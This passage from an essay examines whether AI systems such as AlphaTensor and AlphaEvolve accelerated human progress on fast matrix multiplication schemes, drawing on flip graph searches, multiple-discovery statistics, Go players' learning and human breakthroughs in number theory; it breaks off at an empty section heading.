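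A more important error by Mackenzie makes people look faster than they were. Mackenzie dates Kauers and Moosbauer's 62 multiplications for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×4 matrix to within a week of AlphaTensor's 63. Their October note doesn't cover that format. The 62 comes from the longer paper that explains their search method, *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022), which appeared in December, about two months after AlphaTensor. Mackenzie also writes that the method requires a good starting point, but the pair reached both the 62 and the 47 by starting from the school method.

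### How a flip graph search works

Suppose that a scheme contains these three products, where each letter on the left stands for some sum of matrix entries:

- x · y, which goes into answer P
- x · z, which goes into answer Q
- w · (y + z), which goes into answer P

The products xy and xz share the factor x, so one can replace xy with x(y + z). This adds an unwanted xz to P, which one can cancel by subtracting the product xz, since the scheme computes it anyway. The scheme still has three products and gives the right answers. Kauers and Moosbauer call this step a flip.

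After the flip, x(y + z) and w(y + z) share the factor y + z and go into the same answer. Their sum is (x + w)(y + z), so one product can replace both. This step, called a reduction, leaves two products instead of three. P is now (x + w)(y + z) − xz, which expands to xy + wy + wz, as before.

A flip doesn't shorten a scheme by itself, but it changes the factors, so two that used to differ may then match. The flip graph for a format is a network in which each point is a correct scheme and each link is a flip or a reduction. The program makes random flips until it finds a reduction, makes that reduction, and continues from the shorter scheme.

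For 2×2 matrices, Kauers and Moosbauer could map the whole region around the school method. It contains 272 schemes and 1,183 links, only seven of which are reductions, and Strassen's algorithm is eight steps from the school method. They worked in characteristic 2 because it allows fewer possible factors, so two products are more likely to share one. Some of the schemes they found provably can't be converted to work with ordinary numbers.

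The choice of starting scheme matters because the walk can go sideways or down but never up. An unlucky series of reductions may lead it to a region where no more reductions are available. The well-known 3×3 scheme from 1976 is an extreme case, since a walk that starts there can't move because no flip leads to a different scheme.

The other difficulty is that reductions can be many steps from the school method. None of the roughly 600,000 schemes within four steps of the 3×3 school method allows a reduction. Long walks overcome this for 3×3 matrices, where more than 95% of walks of ten million steps reach the record of 23 multiplications. But *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication* (Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima, 2023) reports that walks of a hundred million steps from the 5×5 school method removed none of its 125 multiplications.

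### What AlphaTensor's 5×5 scheme was worth

Kauers and Moosbauer got further by keeping a pool of 20,000 schemes at each multiplication count and starting new walks from random members of the pool. This reduced the number of multiplications for 5×5 matrices from 125 to 97, one more than AlphaTensor's scheme needs. When they started from AlphaTensor's scheme instead, they reached 95 within seconds. Without that AI-found starting point, they would not have matched AlphaTensor on this format, let alone beaten it.

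The other large formats look different. All counts in this table are for characteristic 2. Arai and colleagues also started their searches from the school method.

| Format | Best before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Flip graph from the school method, 2022 | Flip graph from AlphaTensor's scheme, 2022 | Arai and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4×4 | 49 | 47 | 47 | not tried | 47 |
| 4×4×5 | 64 | 63 | 60 | not tried | 60 |
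| 4×5×5 | 80 | 76 | 76 | not tried | 73 |
| 5×5×5 | 98 | 96 | 97 | 95 | 94 |

On 4×4×5, the flip graph method beat AlphaTensor by three multiplications without using its scheme. 5×5×5 is the only one of the four formats where researchers needed the AI's scheme, and it is also the one that made the news.

Researchers needed the AI result as a starting point for about fourteen months. In December 2023 Arai and colleagues started from the school method and reached 94 multiplications for 5×5 matrices, using a single thread of an ordinary Intel processor. When their program goes too long without finding a reduction, it adds a multiplication by splitting a product, which lets it escape dead ends. It also builds up to large matrices from small ones. It starts with 2×2 matrices, finds a scheme with seven multiplications, adds a column to one of the matrices, searches again, and repeats this until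 it reaches 5×5. Extending a 4×5×5 scheme by a row takes 25 more multiplications, so from a scheme with 73 the 5×5 search can begin at 98 instead of 125.

AlphaTensor's scheme influenced this work even though the program didn't use it. Arai and colleagues list the original method's reliance on the reinforcement-learning result among the problems they set out to fix. A scheme with 95 multiplications was already known, so they knew the walk from the school method was missing something and could look for the fault.

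Moosbauer and Poole (*Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes*, February 2025) found a scheme for multiplying 5×5 matrices with 93 multiplications, a count that later served as a benchmark for AlphaEvolve. Each product in a scheme has three parts: the entries it uses from the first matrix, the entries it uses from the second, and the answers it goes into. For square matrices, a correct scheme stays correct if these three parts are rotated in every product. Moosbauer and Poole searched only among schemes that this rotation leaves unchanged. Nearly all the products in these schemes come in threes, so the program can alter three at once and has far fewer schemes to explore. The 5×5 search takes a few minutes on a laptop.

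The starting point matters even more in this version, because a few products are their own rotations and the program never changes them, so people have to choose them at the outset. Moosbauer and Poole describe this choice as mostly trial and error, but for 6×6 matrices they had some guidance. Their program had found schemes with 157 multiplications, and many of these contained the same group of six products, built entirely from diagonal entries. They worked out by hand that this group and one other product could be replaced with three products, which gave 153. So people can learn from a scheme that a machine produces without explanation, although in this case the scheme came from their own program, which used no AI.

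AlphaTensor's 5×5 scheme did not help researchers find better schemes for ordinary numbers. The schemes descended from it do not work for ordinary numbers, whereas all of the schemes that Moosbauer and Poole found do. Kauers and Moosbauer tried to convert more than 30,000 of the descended schemes, each with 95 multiplications, and failed every time. The 5×5 record for ordinary numbers went from 98 to 97 and then to 93, and people made both improvements without starting from an AI-found scheme.

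### AlphaEvolve's schemes as starting points

When AlphaEvolve's schemes came out in May 2025, researchers could repeat the experiment with much better tools. In *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication*, Kauers and Wood (2025) joined the flip graphs of different matrix formats into one network, so that a search can add or delete a row or column partway through. They started from nine of AlphaEvolve's new schemes. They could not use the other four because those have halves among their coefficients, and the search used arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, in which one half is undefined.

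The searches that started from AlphaEvolve's schemes broke several records, but Kauers and Wood also found all of those improvements in other ways. Their most productive search built each starting point by joining two schemes for smaller formats, in every possible combination, beginning with 2×2, and used no AI-found schemes. Across all their searches, they improved about thirty formats.

AlphaEvolve had reached 90 multiplications for the 4×5×6 format. When Kauers and Wood started from that scheme, they did not improve on 90. When they started from AlphaEvolve's scheme for the smaller 3×5×6 format, they reached 89, though apparently only in characteristic 2. A search that joined small schemes also reached 89.

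A flip graph search can do better from a starting scheme with a higher multiplication count. For 3×4×6, schemes that Kauers and Wood made by extending a 3×4×5 scheme got stuck at 56 multiplications, while schemes made by joining two copies of a smaller one started at 60 and came down to 54. An AI system that aims for the lowest count in each format is therefore not aiming for the best starting points. Kauers and Wood still think that the starting point matters more than luck, settings or computing power, but by 2025 they could make good ones themselves.

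This comparison doesn't rule out all influence, since the researchers knew AlphaEvolve's counts while they worked. It does show that AlphaEvolve's schemes were of little use to them as starting points, whereas AlphaTensor's 5×5 scheme was very useful in 2022.

### The news that 49 could be beaten

Kauers and Moosbauer relied on knowing that AlphaTensor's scheme for 4×4 matrices existed, though they didn't use the scheme itself. They told Quanta Magazine that they had never bothered with the format because they didn't believe anyone could beat two rounds of Strassen's method. Kauers said that if somebody had told them there was something to find, "we could have done that earlier".

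The news that 47 multiplications suffice for 4×4 matrices was valuable because a random walk that has stopped improving looks the same whether it has reached the minimum or is stuck. Kauers and Moosbauer's program takes a target count as an input, and the obvious target for 4×4 had been 49, which they could get by hand. Someone who learns that 47 is possible knows that a search stalled at 49 has to continue and that a week of computing is worthwhile.

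Schemes with 47 multiplications turned out to be common once mathematicians had a reason to look for them. By December 2022 Kauers and Moosbauer had found more than 100,000, all by starting from the school method. Mathematicians had apparently missed them because they had no reason to run such a search for long enough, although earlier computers and search methods may also have been too weak.

Moosbauer and Poole report that the symmetric method, which worked well for 5×5 and 6×6 matrices, found no scheme with fewer than 49 multiplications for 4×4. Without AlphaTensor's results, they could not have said that better schemes exist. If researchers had tried symmetry first, the result would have looked like further evidence that Strassen's count of 49 was the best possible.

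Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, compared the episode to the first mile run in under four minutes, which many people had thought impossible and many runners then achieved. The comparison fits the 4×4 result well but not the 5×5 result, because Kauers and Moosbauer also knew that AlphaTensor had reached 96 multiplications for 5×5, and their best attempt from the school method still ended at 97.

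The evidence that news of the AI results showed researchers where to search is mostly one researcher's account of why he hadn't tried something. The account is honest, but it can't be tested. The team's December paper covers every format with sides from 2 to 5, so they might well have run the 4×4 case eventually even without the news, if only to complete the table.

### Whether people borrowed the method

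Nobody in this line of work took up AlphaTensor's method. The flip graph searches from 2022 to 2025 are random walks with no neural network. A picture caption in Quanta Magazine credits Kauers with having "tweaked the DeepMind approach", but the article describes a conventional search that was already under way. He and Moosbauer tweaked the multiplication scheme DeepMind had found, not its search method.

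The method may have mattered in a looser sense. Mackenzie writes that AlphaTensor reopened combinatorial search, which specialists had dismissed as too slow. Ballard's admiration for DeepMind's results gives this some support, since it suggests that at least one expert had given up on an approach that turned out to work.

Other researchers, including some in Linz, were still doing combinatorial searches before AlphaTensor. Between 2019 and 2021, Kauers, Marijn Heule and Martina Seidl used SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of yes-or-no conditions, to find more than 17,000 schemes for 3×3 matrices. None had fewer than 23 multiplications. Researchers in Tokyo and Warwick later joined in. Kauers and Wood describe the past few years as a time of renewed activity. AlphaTensor's publicity probably contributed to that, but the flip graph may deserve as much credit because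 it gave newcomers a tool that needs little computing power.

If AI results direct where people search, the formats that AI improved should advance faster than the others. This happened up to size 5, where Kauers and Moosbauer set new records only on 4×4×5 and 5×5×5, both of which AlphaTensor had improved. However, these are among the largest formats in that range, and many of the smaller ones may have had no room for improvement. The 6×6 record is evidence against the view. It had stood at 160 multiplications since 2013 and no AI system had improved it, but Moosbauer and Poole lowered it by seven, far more than any of the gains on 5×5.

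### What Go players learned from stronger programs

The matrix evidence comes from about half a dozen people, but the board game Go offers evidence about a much larger group, whose choices changed after AI systems overtook them. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* recounts that AlphaGo had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play the program's most famous move.

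Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, found that human Go players made much better moves after superhuman programs appeared, and that this improvement was associated with more novel moves, meaning ones that players had not made before. To test whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves, the researchers removed every human move that matched the program's best choice. The remaining moves had also improved sharply, so the players had learned something more general than a list of answers.

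Players may also have copied AI moves. *Hybrid social learning* reports that human moves have matched those of a strong program much more often since 2017, when such a program became public, and suggests that people copy AI solutions and keep using them. The two findings are compatible, since a player can memorise some openings and also learn to consider moves that used to look wrong.

Go also helps separate the effect of knowing that better play existed from the effect of having a program to learn from. Everyone who followed the game knew in 2016 that better play existed. But according to *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players that summarises earlier research on Go, the quality of Go players' moves stayed fairly stable until a free program came out in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by about two points in under two years,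 with younger players gaining the most. Shin and a different group of co-workers found that Go players serving in the Korean army, who couldn't use such a program, didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

Merely hearing that AI had found something better did little for Go players, but it was enough for researchers working on 4×4 matrices. The difference probably comes from how easily people can check an answer. Someone who hears that a 47-multiplication scheme exists can have a computer search for one and will recognise it at once. A Go player who hears that better moves exist has no such test, and needs a program to compare moves in each position. Published schemes are also less useful for learning than a program that players can use to analyse any position.

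The Go findings apply only partly to algorithm research. Shin and colleagues measured an association, which leaves open whether the programs made people more inventive and whether that inventiveness improved their play. Go players also have to remember what they learn, while Kauers and Moosbauer could feed AlphaTensor's output directly into a computer search.

This may be why Go players never caught up. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has ever had a rating above 3,900 on the game's usual scale. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. With a gap that large, people lose every game, however much they have learned from the programs.

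## The view that AI found early what people would have found anyway

People were never far behind AI in matrix multiplication, unlike in Go, where the strongest programs pulled far ahead. When Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve in May 2025, several small groups were already setting records with their own search programs. If these groups would soon have reached the same results, AlphaEvolve only found them sooner, and one can try to estimate how much sooner.

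### Fifty-four formats

On 40 of the 54 formats for which Novikov and colleagues report results, earlier work had already done at least as well as AlphaEvolve. These are the other 14:

| Format | Best before | AlphaEvolve | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×4×5 | 33 | 32 | 3.0% |
| 2×4×7 | 46 | 45 | 2.2% |
| 2×4×8 | 52 | 51 | 1.9% |
| 2×5×6 | 48 | 47 | 2.1% |
| 3×4×6 | 56 | 54 | 3.6% |
| 3×4×7 | 66 | 63 | 4.5% |
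| 3×4×8 | 75 | 74 | 1.3% |
| 3×5×6 | 70 | 68 | 2.9% |
| 3×5×7 | 82 | 80 | 2.4% |
| 4×4×4 | 49 | 48 | 2.0% |
| 4×4×5 | 62 | 61 | 1.6% |
| 4×4×7 | 87 | 85 | 2.3% |
| 4×4×8 | 98 | 96 | 2.0% |
| 4×5×6 | 93 | 90 | 3.2% |

One of these follows from another, because multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×8 matrix amounts to multiplying two pairs of 4×4 matrices. A 48-multiplication scheme for 4×4×4 therefore gives a 96-multiplication scheme for 4×4×8.

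The 38 formats where AlphaEvolve equalled the record are ambiguous evidence, because some of those records may be impossible to beat, as Strassen's seven multiplications for 2×2 matrices is proven to be. The more useful cases are those where people had only just set the record. In February 2025, Moosbauer and Poole published a scheme with 93 multiplications for 5×5 matrices, which they found using a flip graph search restricted to symmetric schemes. The previous best for ordinary numbers was 97. Three months later AlphaEvolve also reached 93, starting from an ordinary numerical routine. If DeepMind had published in January, this would have been AlphaEvolve's fifteenth improvement and, at four multiplications, its largest. AlphaEvolve's 156 for 6×6 matrices would also have beaten the old record of 160, which came from splitting the job into four smaller ones of 40 multiplications each, but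 Moosbauer and Poole had already reached 153.

The 4×4×5 format shows the same back-and-forth in smaller steps. For ordinary numbers, its record went from 64 multiplications to 63 with AlphaTensor in October 2022, to 62 with Kauers and Moosbauer that December, and to 61 with AlphaEvolve. Together, the three steps show a record falling by one multiplication at a time to whoever had searched most recently, though the last step alone would look like an AI breakthrough.

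Other rows of the table don't fit this picture. In 1971 John Hopcroft and Leslie Kerr published a general formula for formats with a side of length 2, and it gives 33, 46, 52 and 48 for the first four rows. So no one had lowered those counts in 54 years, and nothing suggests that anyone was about to.

### The 48-multiplication scheme

The result that made the news was a scheme for multiplying 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve the first method to find such a scheme, and say the problem of beating 49 had been open for 56 years outside characteristic 2 (number systems where 1 + 1 = 0).

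Igor Kaporin seems to have found a complex 4×4 scheme with 48 multiplications before AlphaEvolve did. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) credits the scheme to him, citing his paper in a Russian computational mathematics journal from November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve. French researchers who have worked closely on AlphaEvolve's scheme are more cautious, saying that Kaporin announced "a previous similar result". Moran and colleagues also tested the coefficients of Kaporin's scheme.

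Kaporin's method is a version of an old one. The coefficients of a multiplication scheme are treated as unknowns, and they must satisfy a set of equations, written down by Richard Brent in 1970, for the scheme to always give the right answer. For 3×3 matrices and 23 multiplications, there are 621 unknowns and 729 equations, according to *New ways to multiply 3 x 3-matrices* (2019). For 4×4 matrices and 48 multiplications, there are 2,304 unknowns and 4,096 equations. A numerical solver starts from random coefficients and adjusts them to reduce the total error in the equations. If the error reaches zero, the coefficients form a correct scheme. Researchers were finding schemes this way by 2013. Kaporin's title, *Finding complex-valued solutions of Brent equations using nonlinear least squares*, describes the same approach with complex coefficients allowed.

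AlphaEvolve's starting point was much the same. Novikov and colleagues published the changes the system made to the program it received, and the original lines already set up the coefficients as complex numbers, so people had chosen to search there. Over 15 rounds of changes, the language models added a good deal, including random noise to help the search escape dead ends, a penalty that pushes coefficients towards whole and half numbers, and a step that occasionally replaces values at random. They improved a numerical search whose basic design, including the complex coefficients, Kaporin was using at about the same time.

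The two schemes are nevertheless different. A scheme can be rewritten by changing coordinates. Multiplying the first matrix on the right by an invertible matrix Y and the second on the left by Y's inverse leaves the product unchanged, because the two cancel. Doing this on all sides turns one scheme into a family of schemes that all use the same number of multiplications. Moran and colleagues asked when a family that contains a complex scheme also contains one without complex numbers. Each multiplication has three small tables of coefficients, one for each input matrix and one for the answer, and M is the product of the three. If some change of coordinates removes i everywhere, then a single matrix S must satisfy SM = M̄S for all 48 multiplications, where M̄ is M with i replaced by −i, and SS̄ must be the identity matrix. A computer can check whether such an S exists, and none does for Kaporin's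 scheme.

AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices uses complex numbers, but within weeks people had found a version that doesn't need them. One poster in *New 4x4 algorithm found*, a thread on the Julia programming language's forum, had guessed that there was "probably" no version for real matrices. In June 2025, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) gave one whose coefficients are all ordinary fractions, in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. AlphaEvolve's scheme has a group of 32 symmetries, which are coordinate changes that rearrange its 48 multiplications. Applying them to just two of the multiplications produces all 48, 16 from one and 32 from the other. The three therefore only had to find a change of coordinates that removed i from those two multiplications and from four of the symmetries, which was much less work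 than fixing all 48 separately. They did the same for AlphaEvolve's complex scheme for multiplying 3×4 by 4×7 matrices, which uses 63 multiplications.

One family has a member without complex numbers and the other has none, so AlphaEvolve's scheme cannot be Kaporin's in different coordinates. DeepMind's claim to be first also suggests that its researchers hadn't seen his paper. The two groups therefore seem to have reached the same number independently. The version by Dumas and colleagues is not independent, because it is AlphaEvolve's scheme in new coordinates.

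That version matters more in practice than either complex scheme because it avoids the extra operations of complex arithmetic. It works wherever one can divide by 2, which rules out characteristic 2, where AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme applies instead. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, later found another member of the family that handles rounding errors better. By their preferred measure, the bound on its error grows with matrix size n as n to the power 2.39, against 2.77 for Strassen's algorithm. They believe it is the most accurate of the schemes that are faster than the school method.

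Another scheme without complex numbers uses even fewer multiplications, but it assumes that xy equals yx for the matrix entries, so it isn't comparable to the scheme with 48. *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019), by Andreas Rosowski, shows how to multiply an l×n matrix by an n×m matrix with n(lm + l + m − 1)/2 multiplications when n is even, which is 46 for two 4×4 matrices. An older algorithm with the same count and the same assumption requires division by 2, which Rosowski's avoids.

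| Date | Who | Count | Kind of numbers | Source of the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen, applied twice | 49 | any | by hand |
| October 2022 | AlphaTensor | 47 | characteristic 2 | its own search |
| November 2024 | Kaporin | 48 | complex | numerical solver |
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 48 | complex | its own search |
| June 2025 | Dumas and colleagues | 48 | fractions | converted from AlphaEvolve's |
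| March 2026 | Dumas and colleagues | 48 | fractions | same family, more accurate |

The view that AI found early what people would have found anyway gives AlphaEvolve too much credit for reaching 48 multiplications for complex matrices, because a person had already done so. The view is harder to apply to the scheme with fractions. Without AlphaEvolve, the known scheme with 48 multiplications would have been Kaporin's, and no change of coordinates turns that scheme into one for ordinary numbers.

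### What simultaneous discovery does and does not show

Kaporin and AlphaEvolve are a recent case of multiple discovery, which has many precedents. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, such as the calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that once a culture has the necessary parts and enough able people, somebody will put the parts together. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, 179 of which had two discoverers. He argued that multiple discovery is the norm, and that many discoveries with a single discoverer would have had more if others hadn't stopped work when they read that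 somebody had beaten them.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price put rough numbers on this two years later. He noticed that Merton's mix of pairs, triplets and larger groups is about what one would expect if the number of people who find each discovery followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare independent events produce, with an average of one. On that model, the chance that somebody else would have made a discovery without the person who did is 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

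If we knew nothing else about an AI result, 63% would be a plausible guess at the chance that people would have found it anyway. But to say that AI sped up the discovery, we also need to estimate when people would have made it. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Someone who said in 1866 that others would find those laws anyway would have been right, but it took 34 years.

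Lists of multiples also can't show that any particular discovery was inevitable. They include only discoveries made more than once, and nobody can list the discoveries that were never made, which on Price's model are as common as those with a single discoverer. It is also unclear what counts as the same discovery. Ogburn and Thomas could list two rather different machines under one name, and the same problem arises easily even in mathematics. The two 48s are the same discovery if one cares about the number of multiplications, but different ones if one cares about ordinary matrices.

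With that caution in mind, several matching results appeared within months of each other around AlphaEvolve's publication. Besides Kaporin's 48 and the two 93s for 5×5, Novikov and colleagues acknowledge concurrent work that also reached 90 for the 4×5×6 format. The 93s are the weakest case, since the DeepMind team knew what number they had to match.

### How many years AlphaEvolve saved

Suppose that neither Kaporin nor AlphaEvolve had published, and that someone in May 2025 wanted to estimate how soon anybody would beat Strassen's 49 outside characteristic 2. Laplace's rule of succession gives one estimate. It assumes that the record has the same unknown chance of falling every year, and that every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. After n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is then 1/(n + 2). Strassen's 49 had stood for 56 years,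 so the chance was 1 in 58, or 1.7%. The chance that the record survives k more years is (n + 1)/(n + 1 + k), which falls to one half after 57 years. By this estimate, the record had even odds of lasting until 2082, and AlphaEvolve saved about half a century.

This calculation assumes that every year is alike. But even specialists such as Kauers and Moosbauer hadn't bothered with 4×4, which means many of those 56 years weren't really attempts. One could instead count from October 2022, when AlphaTensor showed with its 47 that the number could be beaten at least in characteristic 2. That leaves 2.6 years until May 2025, and the same rule then gives a 22% chance for the next year and even odds within 3.6 years.

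Or one can keep all 56 years but weight each by how much searching a computer could do that year. If computing power doubles every two years, the period from 1969 amounts to about 3.4 years at the latest year's level. That gives 18%, with even odds after 4.4 years, or sooner if computers keep getting faster.

Another approach is to count how often people broke comparable records. Between AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve, people set three records for ordinary numbers in the neighbouring square formats 3×3, 5×5 and 6×6. The 5×5 record went from 98 to 97 and then to 93, the 6×6 record went from 160 to 153, and the 3×3 record didn't change. Three records over three formats and 2.6 years is 0.38 per format per year, which means a 32% chance that a given record is broken within a year and a 50% chance within 1.8 years.

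| Comparison | Chance of beating 49 within a year | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|
| 56 years of failure, all alike | 1.7% | 57 years |
| 56 years of failure, weighted by computing power | 18% | 4.4 years |
| 2.6 years of failure since AlphaTensor | 22% | 3.6 years |
| Neighbouring formats since AlphaTensor | 32% | 1.8 years |

The answer ranges from under two years to nearly sixty, depending on what one compares 4×4 with. The top row is the least credible, because it treats 1975 and 2024 as equally good years for a computer search. The bottom row is also weak, because it depends on which neighbours one picks. Without 3×3, whose record has stood since 1976, the chance rises to 44%. More seriously, the method that set those records may have been unsuited to 4×4. Flip graph searches mostly run in characteristic 2, where one half doesn't exist. The scheme by Dumas and colleagues has many coefficients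 that involve halves, and Moran and colleagues proved that no change of coordinates gives AlphaEvolve's scheme whole-number coefficients. A search in characteristic 2 was therefore unlikely to find it. The symmetric version of the search, which did well on 5×5 and 6×6, found nothing below 49 multiplications for 4×4.

Numerical solvers like Kaporin's handle halves easily, and one had already reached 48 multiplications in complex numbers. People would therefore probably have found a version with fractions within a few years rather than decades. It could have taken longer than 1.8 years, though, because they would have had to find a second family of schemes, and nobody knows how rare those are.

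### Whether anyone can test the claim

Nobody can rerun 2025 without AlphaEvolve, so nobody can settle whether people would have found a particular result anyway. The question is still worth asking, because the claim that people were about to find something implies that they were already making progress towards it, and that progress leaves evidence.

The best evidence for this view is rival results that were finished or begun before the AI result came out. Kaporin's paper is one. Another is the flip graph search that Kauers and Moosbauer were already running when AlphaTensor's paper appeared, though they say they weren't applying it to 4×4 matrices. Work that starts after publication is much weaker evidence, because the researchers know how many multiplications to aim for. But the record can also understate how many people would have found a result, because, as Merton pointed out, researchers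 stop work when someone else publishes first. Once DeepMind had published a scheme with 48 multiplications, anyone halfway to the same scheme had little reason to finish, so the absence of later independent ones shows very little.

This view also gains some support if a method without AI can reach the AI's count. Kauers and Wood recount that in December 2023, Arai and colleagues worked up from 2×2 matrices one format at a time and reached 94 multiplications for 5×5 in characteristic 2, two fewer than AlphaTensor. They knew AlphaTensor's number, so their result shows that their tools were good enough, but not when they would have tried otherwise.

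The third kind of evidence, steady growth in methods and computing power, supports the acceleration reading. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F_2* (2026) gives a short history of flip graphs. It lists improvements by Arai, Moosbauer, Poole, Kauers and Wood, a version for entries that commute, another for products with special structure such as a symmetric answer, and a program by Perminov that runs on graphics processors. Researchers did all of this in under four years without needing a language model. Anyone who projected that history forward from early 2025 would have expected more records soon, at least in the formats that people were searching.

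The case is different for formats that nobody was searching. The count of 33 multiplications for 2×4×5 dates from 1971, and AlphaTensor's team did not lower it when they tested small formats in 2022. After 54 years without an improvement, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 56 chance of one in the next year. Recent records for similar formats offer no reason to raise that estimate, since the counts for all four formats with a side of 2 in AlphaEvolve's table had gone unchanged for just as long. Either people would have taken a long time to find the 32, or they would have found it quickly if anyone had looked, and the years that AlphaEvolve saved on this format depend on when someone would have tried.

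## Whether the speed of catch-up says anything about depth

People often argue that if somebody could improve an AI result within days, the result can't have been deep. The easy-gains reading depends most on this inference, because the other two readings explain fast catch-up without calling the result shallow. Human mathematics offers a test, since people have also quickly improved on discoveries that nobody calls shallow.

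### Two human breakthroughs

Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and until 2013 nobody had proved that some gap between primes occurs infinitely often. That spring Yitang Zhang, a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart. He took a fixed set of 3.5 million offsets and showed that, for infinitely many whole numbers n, adding the offsets to n gives at least two primes. Those two primes can't be further apart than the largest and smallest offsets, which differed by just under 70 million.

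Zhang had not tried to keep either number small. Anyone who could fit 3.5 million suitable offsets into a narrower pattern could lower his bound without any new theory, and by the end of May several people had brought it below 60 million. Terence Tao then organised an online collaboration, Polymath, that reworked every step of the proof so that it needed fewer offsets. In November James Maynard lowered the bound further with a different method that did not need Zhang's hardest estimates.

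| Date | Who | Offsets needed | Gap at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Zhang | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| July 2013 | Polymath | 632 | 4,680 |
| November 2013 | Maynard | 105 | 600 |
| April 2014 | Polymath | 50 | 246 |

Within a year, other people had cut Zhang's bound by a factor of about 285,000, while Kauers and Moosbauer cut AlphaTensor's 5×5 count by about 1%. Zhang's theorem is not shallow, so quick and large improvements to a result are not a sign of shallowness.

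The cap set problem is a similar case. In the card game Set, each card has four features with three possible values each, so the deck has 81 cards. Players look for three cards that, for each feature, are either all alike or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards with no such triple. Mathematicians wanted to know how large a cap set can be when cards have n features, and in particular whether it must be exponentially smaller than the full deck of 3ⁿ cards. On 5 May 2016 Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pach posted a short paper that settled the corresponding question for features with four values. Within about ten days Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt had separately adapted the argument to three values and shown that a cap set has at most about 2.756ⁿ cards. The follow-up solved the more famous problem, and mathematicians took its speed as a sign of how powerful the new idea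 was.

Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, applied the same thought to AlphaTensor. In *Alpha Tensor* (2022), posted on the blog Computational Complexity two weeks after the AlphaTensor paper came out, he mentioned Kauers and Moosbauer's 95-multiplication algorithm and wrote, "Often we see a breakthrough followed by a small improvement." A reader objected that AlphaTensor had gone from 98 multiplications to 96 and Kauers and Moosbauer from 96 to 95, so it was hard to see why the first was a breakthrough and the second a small improvement, especially as each further multiplication is harder to remove. Fortnow asked in reply whether Kauers and Moosbauer would have tried at all if AlphaTensor hadn't shown that such improvements were possible.

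The dates would be the same whether a small improvement followed a breakthrough or another small improvement. Fortnow's remark shows that fast catch-up is compatible with depth, but we need some other reason to think AlphaTensor's result was deep.

The dates can also mislead about how long a result lasted. According to the same post, DeepMind submitted the AlphaTensor paper in October 2021, a year before it came out. The three days between its publication and Kauers and Moosbauer's note show how fast people reacted to the news, but are little evidence of how long they would have needed to find the schemes on their own.

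### An AI disproof of a famous conjecture

A much better test came in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture on the unit distance problem. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points that can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that the unit distance joins points that aren't next to each other. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², each point well inside a grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances and gives about 8n pairs.

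Multiplying the squared distance by more primes that are one more than a multiple of 4 gives a grid point more neighbours at that distance. A squared distance of 5 gives 8, 5 × 13 gives 16 and 5 × 13 × 17 gives 32. But larger distances need a larger grid. The best choice gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs at the chosen distance, for some constant c, so the exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the exponent tends to 1 even for the best possible arrangement of points. The best upper bound, n^(4/3), dates from 1984. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by proving that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances.

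Tao explains the change in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. The points of a grid can be treated as numbers a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers belong to one of many number fields, which are number systems made by adding solutions of equations to the fractions. The degree D of a field measures how much has been added, and for a + bi it is 2. If the distance is built from t primes, each of size about T, then each point has roughly 2^(Dt/2) neighbours at that distance, and the set needs roughly n = T^(Dt/2) points. Each point therefore has about n^(log 2 / log T) neighbours at that distance.

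Erdős kept the degree at 2 and used more and more primes. This requires larger primes, so T grows and the gain shrinks. The model's proof instead uses a fixed set of primes and increases the degree, so T and the gain stay the same. But numbers in fields of high degree usually don't factor uniquely into primes, and the resulting losses can cancel the gain. In 1964, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build infinite sequences of fields in which these losses stay under control. Number theorists knew that work well, but its connection to distances between points was a surprise.

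### What Sawin took from the AI's proof

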